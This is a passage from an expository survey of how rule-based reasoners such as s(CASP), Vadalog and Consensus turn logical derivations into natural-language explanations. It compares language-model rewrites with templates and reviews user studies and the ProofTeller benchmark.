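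The difference matters when a conclusion has more than one justification. Another program in the 2020 paper, which recommends eye treatments, rejects laser surgery for Peter, a short-sighted student. It could do so because he is short of money or because corrective lenses suit him. s(CASP) found the lack of money first, so its tree gives that reason, but a proof rebuilt afterwards could just as well give the lenses.

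Even so, the tree omits the search's dead ends. A query that fails has no successful branch. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write that the justification is then the trace of the negated query. This gives the reader a proof that the answer is "no", which is more useful than a list of failed attempts but doesn't show the search that failed.

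Keeping the record takes little extra time. The heart-failure query took 340 milliseconds without a justification. Producing one added 6% for a short plain text and 15% for the longest version, an English web page. xclingo took almost two minutes on the same query because it had to go through 1,024 answer sets, most of which differed only in treatments irrelevant to the question. These figures come from one query to one program, but they suggest that speed is not a reason to leave out explanations.

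A tree can faithfully show the program's reasoning even when the rules are wrong. If the programmers had overlooked a danger of ACE inhibitors in those 80 pages, the tree would contain no line about it, and a doctor would have to notice the omission. s(CASP) also doesn't check that an attached phrase means the same as its predicate. In the heart-failure program, the phrase for `is(pregnancy)` is "the patient is pregnant or planning to get pregnant". If a clinic used that predicate to record only actual pregnancies, the text would report no evidence of a planned pregnancy, although the clinic had never recorded such plans.

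### When a language model writes the program

In the examples so far, people wrote both the rules and the facts. In *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote the rules by hand but used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate English into facts for s(CASP). In one problem, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left. GPT-3 produced one fact for the 70 shells, another for the 27, and a query about how many she gave Sam. s(CASP) then subtracted and answered 43.

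The justification tree printed in the paper wrongly lists Sam as having 27 shells, while in the translated facts they correctly belong to Joan. This may be only a slip in preparing the paper, but a reader who compares the tree with the story can see that a premise is wrong even though the answer is right.

Having s(CASP) do the reasoning helped the weaker model most. On questions about physical properties, such as whether a toy car meets more resistance on carpet or on wood, it raised a small version of GPT-3 from 63.5% to 85.2% correct. The largest version scored 90.5% with or without it. Language models now reason far better than either version, so the stronger argument for this design today is that people can inspect the reasoning.

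People can also inspect GPT-3's translation, though some errors are much easier to spot than others. GPT-3 sometimes wrote "smoke" where the rules had only "heat", an obvious mistake because no rule mentions smoke. If it had chosen the wrong property from among those the rules cover, s(CASP) would have produced a clean proof about a different question.

More recent systems have language models write the rules as well. *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) uses one to turn passages from the UK government's website into Prolog rules, each linked to its passage. One passage sets two conditions for married couple's allowance: you must not be claiming marriage allowance, and at least one member of the couple must have been born before 6 April 1935. The model's rule includes both conditions, but its note on the first reads "the user or their partner", while the passage says only "you". The link makes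 such a change easy to find for anyone who checks the rule against its passage.

Their system also handles missing information differently from default negation. When a rule depends on a fact about the user, the system prompts the user for it. If the user doesn't know, the system tries both "true" and "false" and answers only if both give the same result. On 8,276 questions it was right 61.1% of the time, against 42.8% for the same language model without Prolog. But in 31% of cases where the right answer was "yes", it responded that it needed more information. Gann and Gertz suspect that the model had written unnecessary conditions into the rules. When information really was missing, the system still answered "yes" or "no" about a third of the time.

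### Moxia: an explanation limited to the recorded steps

*Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) relies much less on a language model. It answers mathematical questions using 5,741 fixed problem types, each with its own solver. A language model is used only when needed to transcribe the question into the form the solver expects. The solver computes the answer and records its steps, and another component turns those steps into prose. That component has no access to the question or to a language model, so it cannot add steps that the solver did not record.

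In one problem, seven people sit at a round table and no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may be neighbours. The language model supplies two numbers, seven people and three who must sit apart. According to the explanation, the other four can sit in 3! = 6 ways, which leaves four gaps between them. The three can then take different gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144.

On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a well-known set of competition questions, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly and declined the other 220. Bruno designed the problem types with these questions in view, so the result measures how many of them the types cover, not how well Moxia does on new ones. Moxia gave a derivation for 4,770 of the correct answers. Three of the other ten came from a fallback reasoner that records no derivation. For the remaining seven, the code that produces the derivation declined the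 problem, and Moxia stated that no explanation was available.

In those seven cases, a solver could answer but its derivation code could not, which suggests that Moxia's steps are not an automatic log like the s(CASP) tree. The prose can't go beyond the recorded steps, but it depends on programmers to record the right ones. Bruno found a related problem when checking formal theorems that Moxia generates with many of its answers. Two theorems were false, although the corresponding answers were correct. He has since repaired both theorems.

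Transcription is the weaker point on unfamiliar questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Moxia answered 1,100 of 1,319 and got 171 of those wrong. On a version with harder numbers, it got 291 of its 921 answers wrong. Bruno writes that a badly transcribed word problem is "solved faithfully and wrongly". To catch this, the reader has to compare the transcription with the original question.

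### English with one meaning per sentence

That comparison would be easier if the transcription were in English. A controlled natural language, such as the long-established Attempto Controlled English, is a fragment of English with restricted grammar and vocabulary, in which every sentence has exactly one logical meaning. One proposal is for language models to write their reasoning in such a language. A program could then translate each sentence into logic and check the steps, and people could read the same sentences without separate verbalization.

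*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) rejects this option for its tests of language models, arguing that any controlled natural language is in practice a formal language, and that making models write in one would cause more problems than it solved.

Controlled English can also mislead readers. Unlike a formula, it looks familiar, so people will read it as ordinary English. The question put to Chat-80 about arms exports to Africa, for example, had two readings. In a controlled language, a convention would fix one of them, but a reader who had never learned the convention could still take the other.

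## Financial rules at the Bank of Italy: templates compared with language models

Financial supervisors need to know who controls a company, often through a chain of shareholdings. The Bank of Italy traces this control with Vadalog, a reasoner it developed with the University of Oxford and TU Wien. Vadalog applies rules to a graph of companies, banks and people, in which each link records who owns what share of a company. Users write the rules in an extension of Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases.

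s(CASP) starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it. The usual description of Datalog runs the other way. A procedure called the chase applies every rule to the stored facts, adds the conclusions to them, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The record of the process, the chase graph, has an arrow from each fact to the facts derived from it.

### How A comes to control C

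In Baldazzi, Bellomarini and Sallinger's *Reasoning in the Financial Space with the Vadalog System*, a company controls another if it commands more than half of the votes, with one vote per share. Three rules express this. In slightly simplified notation, with a comma for "and", they are:

```
Owns(x, y, s)                  →  ControlledShares(x, y, y, s)   (direct rule)
Control(x, z), Owns(z, y, s)   →  ControlledShares(x, z, y, s)   (indirect rule)
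ControlledShares(x, _, y, s),
  total = sum(s), total > 0.5  →  Control(x, y)                  (majority rule)
```

ControlledShares(x, z, y, s) means that x controls the fraction s of y's shares through z. When x owns the shares itself, the direct rule sets z to y. The underscore means that the majority rule adds up the shares across all intermediaries.

Suppose that company A owns 56% of B, and B owns 62% of C. The chase reaches A's control of C in four steps:

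| Step | Rule | New fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | direct | ControlledShares(A, B, B, 0.56) | A controls 56% of B's shares directly |
| 2 | majority | Control(A, B) | That is more than half, so A controls B |
| 3 | indirect | ControlledShares(A, B, C, 0.62) | A controls B's 62% of C |
| 4 | majority | Control(A, C) | That is more than half, so A controls C |

The chase also derives that B controls C, but A's control of C doesn't depend on that fact, so an explanation can leave it out.

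Control is different from financial interest. A's interest in C is the product of the two shares, 0.56 × 0.62, or about 35%. Under European Central Bank rules, two companies have a "close link" if this interest, added up over all the paths between them, is at least 20%, so A and C have a close link as well. Companies this closely connected cannot guarantee each other's debts in certain credit operations. A text that confused control with financial interest could lead a supervisor to think that A owns 62% of C.

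In practice, Vadalog derives facts only when a query needs them. It starts with the rules that could answer the query and works back through the rules that supply their facts until it reaches the data. It records the steps behind each result, so a text based on that record can accurately describe how the system reached the result.

### Adding up shares in a circle

Control often depends on several stakes. Suppose A also owns 30% of company H, and C owns another 25%. Neither stake is a majority, but A controls C, so the majority rule adds them up to 55% and A controls H. The rules have to record the intermediaries because a Datalog database keeps only one copy of each fact. If two subsidiaries each held 30% of H and the facts didn't name them, the sum would include only one of the stakes.

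The rules are also circular, because the total depends on which companies A controls, and that depends on the totals. Databases usually forbid sums in circular rules, but Vadalog allows them by using a running total that can only go up. Once A's total passes half, it stays above half, so Vadalog can safely conclude that A has control without finishing the sum.

An explanation has to follow the order in which Vadalog drew its conclusions. Suppose A owns 60% of B, B owns 60% of C, and C owns 10% of B. A ends up controlling 70% of B, but citing that total as the reason A controls B would be circular, since A controls C's 10% only because it already controls B. The explanation should list only the stakes Vadalog had counted when it concluded that A controls B.

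### A language model rewrites the record

Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning*, combined Vadalog's record with a language model. They demonstrated the system on artificial data that imitated the Bank of Italy's real ownership graph. A user clicks on a link in the graph or types a question, such as how A controls C. The model translates a typed question into a fact, in this case Control(A, C). A program checks that Vadalog has derived this fact, so the system cannot explain one that the model invented. The model could still pick another derived fact by mistake, such as Control(A, B), and the user would then get a correct explanation of the wrong fact.

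Next, the program works backwards through the chase graph and collects every step that led to the fact. For a sum, it also collects the contributions. Then it turns each step into a sentence, much as the Ulm program does for a single rule. A glossary supplies a phrase for each predicate, "and" joins the conditions, and the greater-than sign becomes "is higher than". Every sentence has the form "Since …, then …". The third step, for example, begins "Since A controls B and B owns 0.62 shares of C".

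The result for A and C has four sentences and 70 words. It is complete but clumsy, so the system prompts the language model for a more readable version, which has three sentences and 37 words. It begins, "A's direct ownership of 0.56 of B translates to its control over B." The rest says that A controls 62% of C through B and that, since this exceeds half, A controls C.

The text that the model rewrites contains company names and shareholdings. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024), in *Please, Vadalog, tell me why*, therefore ran Llama 2-70B, a model with downloadable weights, on the enterprise's own servers. The method also uses a strong general model, such as GPT-4, to write training examples for the local one. To keep the data private, a program gives the general model only the rules in English, with placeholders for names and numbers. The general model writes questions and answers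 with the same placeholders, and the program then fills them in.

| When the method uses a model | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Before use, to write training examples | rules with placeholders |
| When a user types a question | the question, including any names in it |
| When the system produces an explanation | the names, shares and steps of the derivation |

This protects the company data but not the rules. A bank with secret rules for detecting fraud, for instance, would not want to send them to an outside model either.

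Baldazzi and colleagues found that even after training, the model could not answer complex questions about how and why a fact held, so they had the system retrieve the recorded derivation and give it to the model each time.

### What disappeared in the rewriting

The rewritten text, which Baldazzi and colleagues call highly accurate, omits the original's comparison of the first shareholding with the threshold of one half. It keeps the comparison for the second shareholding, and its last sentence gives the threshold, so a reader can probably fill the gap.

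Another example has a more serious omission. A trader, EGTech, buys 0.3 units of an asset at time 1, when the price is $124, and sells them at time 9 for $147 a unit. The position cost 0.3 × 124 = $37.20 and brought in 0.3 × 147 = $44.10, for a profit of $6.90. Under the rules, an order is accepted only if the market is not closed at the time. The system's explanation of the profit includes the order's acceptance but omits this condition.

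| Condition in the derivation | In the language model's text? |
|---|---|
| **Control of C** | |
| A owns 56% of B | yes |
| 56% is more than half | no |
| B owns 62% of C | yes |
| 62% is more than half | yes |
| **EGTech's profit** | |
| Order for 0.3 units at time 1 | yes |
| Market not closed at time 1 | no |
| Price of $124 at time 1 | yes |
| Sale at time 9 | yes |
| Price of $147 at time 9 | yes |
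| Sale later than purchase | yes, from the times |

Two of the ten conditions are missing. Both texts kept all the amounts but omitted a condition that a step required. A program that only checked whether every name and number from the derivation appeared in the text would pass both.

The missing market condition, like the line about pregnancy in the heart-failure example, is based only on the absence of a record. If someone had failed to enter a closure, an auditor reading the text would have no reason to look for it.

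These are only two short examples, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Newer models would probably do better on them. But each rewriting could omit something, so someone has to check every text against its derivation, and there is more to check when the derivation is longer.

### Templates from the rules, before any data

*Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating explanations from templates instead of having a language model rewrite each derivation. A program analyses the business rules in advance and finds a finite set of reasoning patterns, which are the ways the rules connect. Explanations are generated from these patterns, so the text for one pattern can cover several rules. When a user asks about a particular fact, a program matches the recorded derivation to the patterns and fills in the names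 and numbers.

Three patterns are enough for the control rules. The wording here is only an illustration:

| Pattern | Rules covered | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Direct majority | direct, majority | [x] owns [s] of [y]'s shares. This is a majority, so [x] controls [y]. |
| Majority through another company | indirect, majority | [x] controls [z], which owns [s] of [y]'s shares. This is a majority, so [x] controls [y]. |
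| Joint majority | any mixture of direct and indirect, then majority | [x] controls [y] because these stakes add up to [total], which is a majority: [list of holders and stakes]. |

For A and C, the program would use the direct pattern and then the pattern for control through another company: "A owns 56% of B's shares. This is a majority, so A controls B. A controls B, which owns 62% of C's shares. This is a majority, so A controls C." This text has 31 words, fewer than Llama 2's, and includes both comparisons with one half. The program could also drop the repeated "A controls B".

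A finite set of patterns works for chains of any length because the rules can repeat but can combine in only a limited number of ways. Only the majority rule produces control facts. Each stake in its total comes either from the direct rule, which uses an ownership record, or from the indirect rule, which uses an ownership record and an earlier control fact. The majority rule also produced that earlier fact, so the program can explain it with the same three patterns. Since the chase graph has no cycles, working backwards always ends at ownership records.

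Suppose a chain of companies has ten links, with each company owning a majority of the next. The derivation has 20 steps, and the "Since …, then …" method produces 20 sentences. The template explanation uses the direct pattern once and the pattern for another company nine times. A chain of a thousand links would need no new pattern, but its explanation would be too long to be readable.

Templates for rules that add up stakes have a gap that takes a list, because any number of stakes can make up a majority and writing a separate sentence pattern for each number would never cover every case. If A controls H through its own 30% stake and C's 25%, the list has two entries, and the program explains how A controls C before it gives the list.

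Because the patterns depend only on the rules, the bank can produce explanations without giving an outside model access to company data. Colombo and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for the method. A language model could still polish the style of each template in advance, without access to any data, while the gaps are empty. An employee would then check the result. Each template would need checking only once, however many explanations the bank later produced from it.

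### Quality, omissions and usefulness

Colombo and colleagues report that their explanations are comparable in quality to those written by language models. They claim that their method has the advantage of keeping data inside the institution and guaranteeing correct and complete explanations, whereas a language model may leave out something critical.

By contrast, *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found language models better than templates on quality. Its system, LENS, used language models to explain logic programs that a computer had learned. Other language models scored these explanations higher than handwritten templates, and experts checked the results. The templates were for a different kind of program, so the two findings don't contradict each other. They suggest that how templates compare with language models depends a good deal on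 how well the templates are written.

The same researchers then tested whether the LENS explanations helped people learn strategies for choosing which case to examine next. People who read them did no better than people who learned on their own, so high ratings were a poor guide to whether the texts were useful. Short explanations by experts may have helped those who were already good at the task, although that analysis was exploratory.

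### What "correct and complete" can guarantee

The guarantee is that the text will not omit a step of the derivation by accident, provided that the patterns cover every way the rules can combine and the program puts the right values in the right gaps. The argument about working backwards shows that such coverage is possible for the three control rules. There is no comparable argument for a language model that writes freely.

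The guarantee also holds only if the recorded derivation uses the rules that the program analysed. Reasoning programs often rewrite rules to make them run faster. *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* (2026) points out that this can preserve every conclusion and still change the structure of the derivations considerably. For example, an engine might add a shortcut rule that anyone who owns more than half of a company controls it. The shortcut is valid, but derivations that use it no longer contain the ControlledShares step. A program looking for the original pattern would then have to translate the derivation back or report that it had found no match.

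#### The wording of a template

A correctly matched pattern can still be worded wrongly. One of the training answers in Baldazzi and colleagues' 2024 work explains A's control of C by saying that A "owns a total combined number 0.62 of its shares" through subsidiaries. Every value is in the right gap, but B owns the 62%. A controls the votes of those shares, and its own interest in C is only 35%.

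Another answer has the pattern "<x> controls <y> as it owns <s> shares, which is the majority". This works for A and B. If a program used it for A and H and filled in A's direct stake, the sentence would be wrong, because 30% is not a majority. The template needs a condition limiting it to cases where a single direct stake is enough for control.

A template that begins "The company [x]" would sometimes be false, because the Bank of Italy's graph also includes people. Language models are prone to the same type of mistake when they put rules into English. *Rule2Text* (2025) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain rules from a large general knowledge graph and found that the model persistently had trouble identifying what type of thing a variable stood for. To address this, it added the types to the instructions.

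A person can find all these faults by reading the templates, which is practical because there are finitely many. If nobody notices a fault, the program will repeat the same false sentence in every explanation that uses that template. A language model's mistakes are less predictable, but a mistake in one rewriting need not recur in the next.

Some of Vadalog's other rules would be harder to word. One set of rules about collateral for loans attaches probabilities to its conclusions, because lenders may apply the regulations differently. A plain "since … then" sentence would present a rule that applies with probability 0.9 as certain. Vadalog also only estimates the probability of the final conclusion, since calculating it exactly would take too long, and an accurate explanation would have to present it as an estimate.

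#### The rules themselves

A template also cannot show that a business rule is right. The control rules treat each share as one vote. If B had issued non-voting shares, A might own 56% of B and still be unable to outvote the other shareholders. The ownership figure in the text and the application of the majority rule would both be correct, but the conclusion that A controls B would be wrong.

The published versions of the rules also differ. Under the 2024 version of the indirect rule, if A controls B and B owns 60% of A, Vadalog derives that A controls itself. A template would explain this derivation accurately, even though the conclusion is absurd. The 2025 version adds a condition that excludes this case.

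Baldazzi and colleagues describe the threshold for close links in English as "at least 20%". Their demonstration uses this threshold, but the rule in their longer paper requires more than 20%. If A owned exactly 20% of a company and had no other connection to it, only the demonstration's rule would produce a close link. A supervisor using the longer paper's rule would see no link to click on and get no explanation, because the templates cover only facts that Vadalog has derived.

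## Maritime surveillance: how much of a proof to tell

The Bank of Italy's templates can put every step of a derivation into words, but a busy reader may not want every step. Analysts who monitor shipping face this problem with Consensus, a system from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation. Blom and colleagues added a layer to Consensus that explains its answers at several levels of detail.

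*Consensus* (Lambert, Saulwick and Trentelman, 2015) describes how the system combines sensor tracks with spoken and written English. The system translates them into one logical language, reasons over the result and answers questions in English. It accepts a controlled form of English called Lexpresso. When a sentence is ambiguous, the user chooses the intended meaning.

Their demonstration uses a fictional war. Blueland's intelligence service intercepts an email from Paula Lands, who is on a yacht, gives her coordinates and reports seeing a ferry in a convoy. An officer asks, "Can she see it?", where "it" is Blueland's own secret convoy. Consensus reasons roughly as follows:

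- Lands is on board the yacht, so she is at the yacht's coordinates.
- She reports seeing something, so she is the kind of thing that can see.
- Anything of that kind can see whatever is less than 22 km away.
- The secret convoy is less than 22 km from the yacht, so she can see it.

The 22 km rule is rough, and Lambert and colleagues note that the calculation may have to allow for the earth's curvature and obstructions. The officer also wants to know whether the convoy Lands saw was the secret one, but the proof shows only that Lands could have seen the secret convoy.

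*Information Fusion for Maritime Domain Awareness* (Saulwick, Trentelman and colleagues, 2019) applied the system to illegal fishing, where it picks out candidate cases for analysts. Consensus turns a question such as "Who was illegally fishing?" into formulas and answers it using a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of formulas true together. Consensus can then produce a proof trace. Blom and colleagues say the trace may suit an engineer debugging the system but is too complex for the people who have to act on the answer. They don't describe how the trace relates to the solver's search, so it is unclear whether a text based on the trace is faithful to the system as well as to the proof.

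### The explanation graph

The explanation layer first turns the trace into a graph. Each node holds one of four kinds of content:

- **Told knowledge** is what someone has reported to the system, such as a patrol's sighting of a ship.
- **Background knowledge** is what the system already knew about the subject, such as the boundaries of fishing zones.
- **Inference rules** include both general rules of logic and definitions or regularities specific to the subject.
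- **Inferred knowledge** is whatever the rules produce, including the final conclusion.

In one of the published examples, a ship called the Sea Witch is sending out a false identity number by radio. It is in the Norfolk Island Offshore Fishery, which is an exclusive economic zone (EEZ), an area of sea where one country controls the fishing. In simplified form, the graph is:

```
told: authority reports false number  → (1) the number is false
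told: patrol reports ship in fishery  → (2) the ship is in the fishery
background: the fishery is an EEZ     → (3) the fishery is an EEZ
(2), (3) → "and" rule                 → (4) both (2) and (3)
(1), (4) → "and" rule                 → (5) all of (1), (2) and (3)
(5)      → false-number rule          → the ship is probably fishing illegally
```

The numbered statements are inferred knowledge, but none adds anything new. The first three repeat the system's starting facts, and the other two join them.

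### Three rules for shortening

Blom and colleagues apply three rules in a fixed order to shorten the graph. Flatten Logic removes repeated facts and steps that only join facts with "and". Flatten Rules removes the remaining inference rules, which otherwise appear in the text as footnotes. Filter Knowledge removes background facts and others that seem less relevant.

The table shows the effect on the Sea Witch text. The first two versions are condensed from published ones, and the last two are written from the definitions of the remaining rules.

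| Rules applied | Text |
|---|---|
| None | The authority reports that the Sea Witch is sending a false number. Consequently, it is sending a false number. A patrol saw it in the fishery. Consequently, it is in the fishery. The fishery is an EEZ. Consequently, the fishery is an EEZ. Consequently, the ship is in the fishery and the fishery is an EEZ. Consequently, the ship is sending a false number, it is in the fishery and the fishery is an EEZ. It follows that it is probably fishing illegally.\* |
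| Flatten Logic | The authority reports that the Sea Witch is sending a false number. A patrol saw it in the fishery. The fishery is an EEZ. It follows that it is probably fishing illegally.\* |
| Flatten Logic, Flatten Rules | The same four sentences, without the footnote. |
| All three | The authority reports that the Sea Witch is sending a false number. A patrol saw it in the fishery. It follows that it is probably fishing illegally. |

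\* Footnote: Past data show that a ship sending a false number in an EEZ is probably fishing illegally.

Flatten Logic alone cuts nine sentences to four. The word "probably" matters in all four versions because the rule supports only a probable conclusion. But the heading on the page that study participants saw stated the prediction as fact.

### Whether the conclusion still follows

Blom and colleagues want each shortened graph to entail the conclusion. They also describe this aim as letting the user reach the same conclusion from the shortened graph as from the original. These requirements differ because a user can draw on other knowledge to reach a conclusion that the graph alone doesn't entail.

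Flatten Logic meets both requirements, since it loses no fact or substantive rule. After Flatten Rules, the text no longer entails the conclusion, because a false number in an EEZ does not imply illegal fishing without a rule connecting them. After Filter Knowledge, the text also no longer states that the fishery is an EEZ, so the conclusion follows only if the reader supplies both the rule and that fact.

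Readers can sometimes do this. Most people would accept that cold, humidity, strong winds and heavy snow make a blizzard likely. But in another example, a ship counts as fishing illegally if it takes part in a transshipment (a transfer of catch between vessels at sea) without authorization to transfer fish. One of the defence experts in the study called this definition "not at all obvious", because it need not involve actual fish.

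Facts about particular ships are harder still to supply. In the transshipment example, the Sea Witch meets a vessel called the Fox Carrier. The text after Flatten Logic includes four facts that Filter Knowledge later removes:

- The ships' reported positions are less than 500 metres apart.
- Both ships have been stationary for more than three hours.
- The Fox Carrier is a refrigerated cargo ship.
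- The meeting is more than 40 km from shore.

The footnoted definitions require all four facts. A reader could work out the distance between the ships from their coordinates, but not the other three. The shortest text reports that a patrol saw the ships at neighbouring coordinates and that the Sea Witch had turtles on board, then concludes that a transshipment was under way. Two ships that happened to pass close by would fit that description equally well.

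The time the ships spent stationary is evidence about their behaviour, so it is odd to treat it as background. In a cyclone example, Filter Knowledge removed the forecast that the storm would reach land at about 130 km/h but kept the general fact that a cyclone of that speed is Category 2.

Footnotes can at least expose such gaps. One example predicts a high risk of thunderstorm asthma from pollen, lightning and humidity, and Filter Knowledge removes the humidity forecast. The footnote lists high humidity as a condition, so a careful reader can see that the text hasn't established it. Without the footnote, the reader couldn't tell from the text that anything was missing.

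### What readers preferred

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded 12, mainly for nonsensical answers or implausible completion times, and analysed the other 111. They describe 18 scenarios about the sea and the weather, but the 18 pages in their appendix contain only 12 different stories.

Each participant played an analyst and read six pages. Each page showed a prediction and two explanations side by side, one shorter than the other. Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether they understood why the system had made the prediction, and whether each explanation was detailed enough, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. They also said whether the longer explanation added helpful information.

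Longer explanations generally scored higher, which seems to conflict with work by researchers in Dresden, who found a preference for short proofs. The size of the difference depended on what the shorter text left out. The table gives average ratings before and after a rule shortened the text.

| Rule applied | Understood | Satisfying | Complete | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatten Logic | 5.84 → 5.73 | 5.14 → 5.57 | 5.89 → 5.35 | 5.46 → 5.70 |
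| Flatten Rules | 5.97 → 5.35 | 5.74 → 5.09 | 5.94 → 5.12 | 5.97 → 5.18 |
| Filter Knowledge, with footnotes | 6.23 → 6.00 | 5.71 → 5.77 | 6.09 → 5.80 | 5.94 → 5.83 |
| Filter Knowledge, without footnotes | 6.08 → 5.58 | 5.83 → 5.05 | 5.75 → 4.78 | 6.10 → 5.70 |

#### Trivial steps

Removing trivial logical steps did not clearly harm understanding, satisfaction or trust. About 65% of participants found nothing helpful in the extra text, and many complained of repetition. Blom and colleagues report no significant difference on any of the five questions, but their results show that participants rated the full text higher for detail and completeness (p = 0.018 for each). Some readers may have taken the repetition for thoroughness.

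#### Rules in footnotes

Removing the footnoted rules lowered all five ratings by roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points. Participants said the rules helped them connect the facts, and Blom and colleagues conclude that an explanation should keep the rules.

The footnotes may not fully explain why the texts that had them did better. On seven of the ten pages that compared a text with footnotes to one without, the text without them also lacked the sentence stating the conclusion. One participant called such a text about fog "disjointed" and praised the other version for including the prediction as well as the reasons. Flatten Rules is defined to remove only rules, so it should leave conclusions in place. For brevity, Blom and colleagues did not describe how they turned graphs into English, so readers can't tell which step dropped the sentences.

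#### Background facts

The two rows for Filter Knowledge come from different stories. In the one with footnotes, the removed facts included that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 and that the Celtic Sea is not alive. About three quarters of participants found nothing helpful in the longer versions, and one called the temperature comparison "common sense level information". Participants showed their annoyance more clearly in their comments than in their ratings, which were still slightly higher for the longer texts on four of the five questions.

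Without footnotes, the removed facts included the humidity forecast for the asthma warning and the ground swelling that pointed to magma under a volcano. All five ratings fell. The two rows most likely differ because one set of facts was obvious and the other was evidence, though Filter Knowledge treats both as background.

Five people with a defence background, not all from the maritime field, rated only the maritime examples. They also tended to prefer the longer texts. They objected to repetition and statements of common sense, and most used the footnotes to confirm what they already believed. Five people are too few for statistical conclusions, but the objection to the transshipment definition shows that even experts can need a rule spelled out.

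#### How strong the statistics are

Blom and colleagues set their significance level at 0.1. At that level, a test will show a difference one time in ten when there is none, so four or five of their 45 tests could be expected to show one by chance. They also apply the level inconsistently, treating one result with p = 0.083 as not significant. The smaller differences depend on the choice of level, but the case for the footnoted rules doesn't, because all five of its p-values are 0.011 or lower.

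### Simple and complex explanations in psychology

Psychologists have found preferences for both simple and complex explanations. Blom and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the causes in an explanation. They take this measure from Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, but the experiments in that paper supported a different measure, the number of causes left unexplained.

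In one of these experiments, an alien had symptoms that took two diseases to explain. Participants chose between an explanation in which the diseases arose independently and one in which a third disease had caused both. Eighty-three percent chose the second explanation, which has three causes instead of two but leaves only one of them unexplained.

By this measure, the first two shortening rules don't make the Sea Witch explanation simpler, because it still starts from the same three facts. Filter Knowledge reduces them to two in the text, but the proof still depends on the omitted fact that the fishery is an EEZ. Pacer and Lombrozo's participants chose between rival accounts of what had happened, one of which assumed less than the other. Their preference is therefore weak evidence about how much of a single proof to tell.

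Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) propose in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. In one of their studies, 523 people rated explanations of events such as a baseball team's run of bad seasons. Satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for each extra point of complexity in the explanation when the event was described with three details, and by 0.24 when it was described with one.

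Blom and colleagues suggest that their participants preferred detail because connecting evidence to a prediction is a complex task. They also cite *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, which proposes that people use an explanation's simplicity to judge how probable it is before considering the evidence, and its complexity to judge how well it fits the evidence. Participants in the ship and weather study had to judge the fit. Both accounts are plausible, but the study tested neither, since it did not vary the task or the complexity of the events.

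Zemla et al. (2023) found that the preference for simple explanations weakens when explanations include mechanisms, accounts of how a cause produces its effect. This finding may fit the footnotes better, because a rule in a footnote similarly shows how the facts lead to the conclusion.

People give much less detail when they do the explaining. Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026), in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, showed 301 people claims and objections to those claims, then asked them to select arguments that explained why each claim held. In the harder problems, no single argument could answer all three objections, yet 53% of the explanations contained only one argument. Only 18% were logically sufficient. A program that imitated human explainers would therefore often leave out premises that the conclusion needs.

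### Satisfaction and decisions

Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. People may prefer explanations that don't help them decide. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) gave people diagrams of causes and asked them to choose the best advice on matters such as body weight. People chose better with a simple diagram of the relevant causes than with a complex one, and even a little extra information made their choices worse. When participants could choose how much information to see, those who sought the most complex diagrams did worse.

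This result supports removing the comparison of temperatures, but not the time that two ships spent side by side. The extra information in Kleinberg and Marsh's diagrams was irrelevant to the right choice, whereas Filter Knowledge often removed premises of the proof.

The maritime study also included no deliberately wrong predictions, so it could not measure error detection. However, six of the 18 pages accidentally place a ship at a latitude of about 156 or 160 degrees north, although the maximum is 90. An analyst who had to send a patrol to the ship would need to notice this mistake, but none of the published comments mentions it, and a satisfaction rating cannot show whether anyone noticed.

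## ProofTeller: language models explain proofs already known to be correct

Consensus shortens its explanations with fixed rules, which can remove needed premises along with obvious facts. A language model could in principle process each proof separately and keep what matters to the reader. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, December 2025) is a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models, that tests how well they do this.

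Reasoning programs supply the proofs, so the derivations are valid before a language model explains them. A premise can still be false, as when Ada's training had lapsed, but any misstatement of the reasoning comes from the model's explanation. The Bank of Italy's templates fix in advance which steps a text mentions, whereas in ProofTeller the model has to select them.

### Three subjects and three tasks

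The benchmark has 150 proofs, 50 on each subject:

| Subject | Example of a conclusion | Reader of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMUG-S, a line of cells from an ovarian cancer, is an immortal human cell line | a tenth-grade student learning about cells |
| Recipes | Bread is a vegan recipe | a sixth-grade student learning about allergens and diets |
| Drones | Drone d is at warning level 4 | a pilot monitoring an autonomous drone |

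Most of the proofs are too long to read out to a pilot. In a July 2026 follow-up with the same title, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues give the average length as 17.5 inferences in biology, 20.5 in recipes and 24.6 in drones. A model receives the whole proof in logical notation and has three tasks:

1. Choose up to three steps that contribute most to the conclusion.
2. Summarize the proof, including its conclusion.
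3. Write a message of no more than 15 to 20 words that tells the reader which condition led to the conclusion.

Two graduate students did the same tasks without AI tools. They practised on ten proofs per subject, received detailed feedback from an expert, and then divided the other 120 proofs between them, so the human standard for most proofs is one student's work. The students' summaries average 75 words and their messages about 14.

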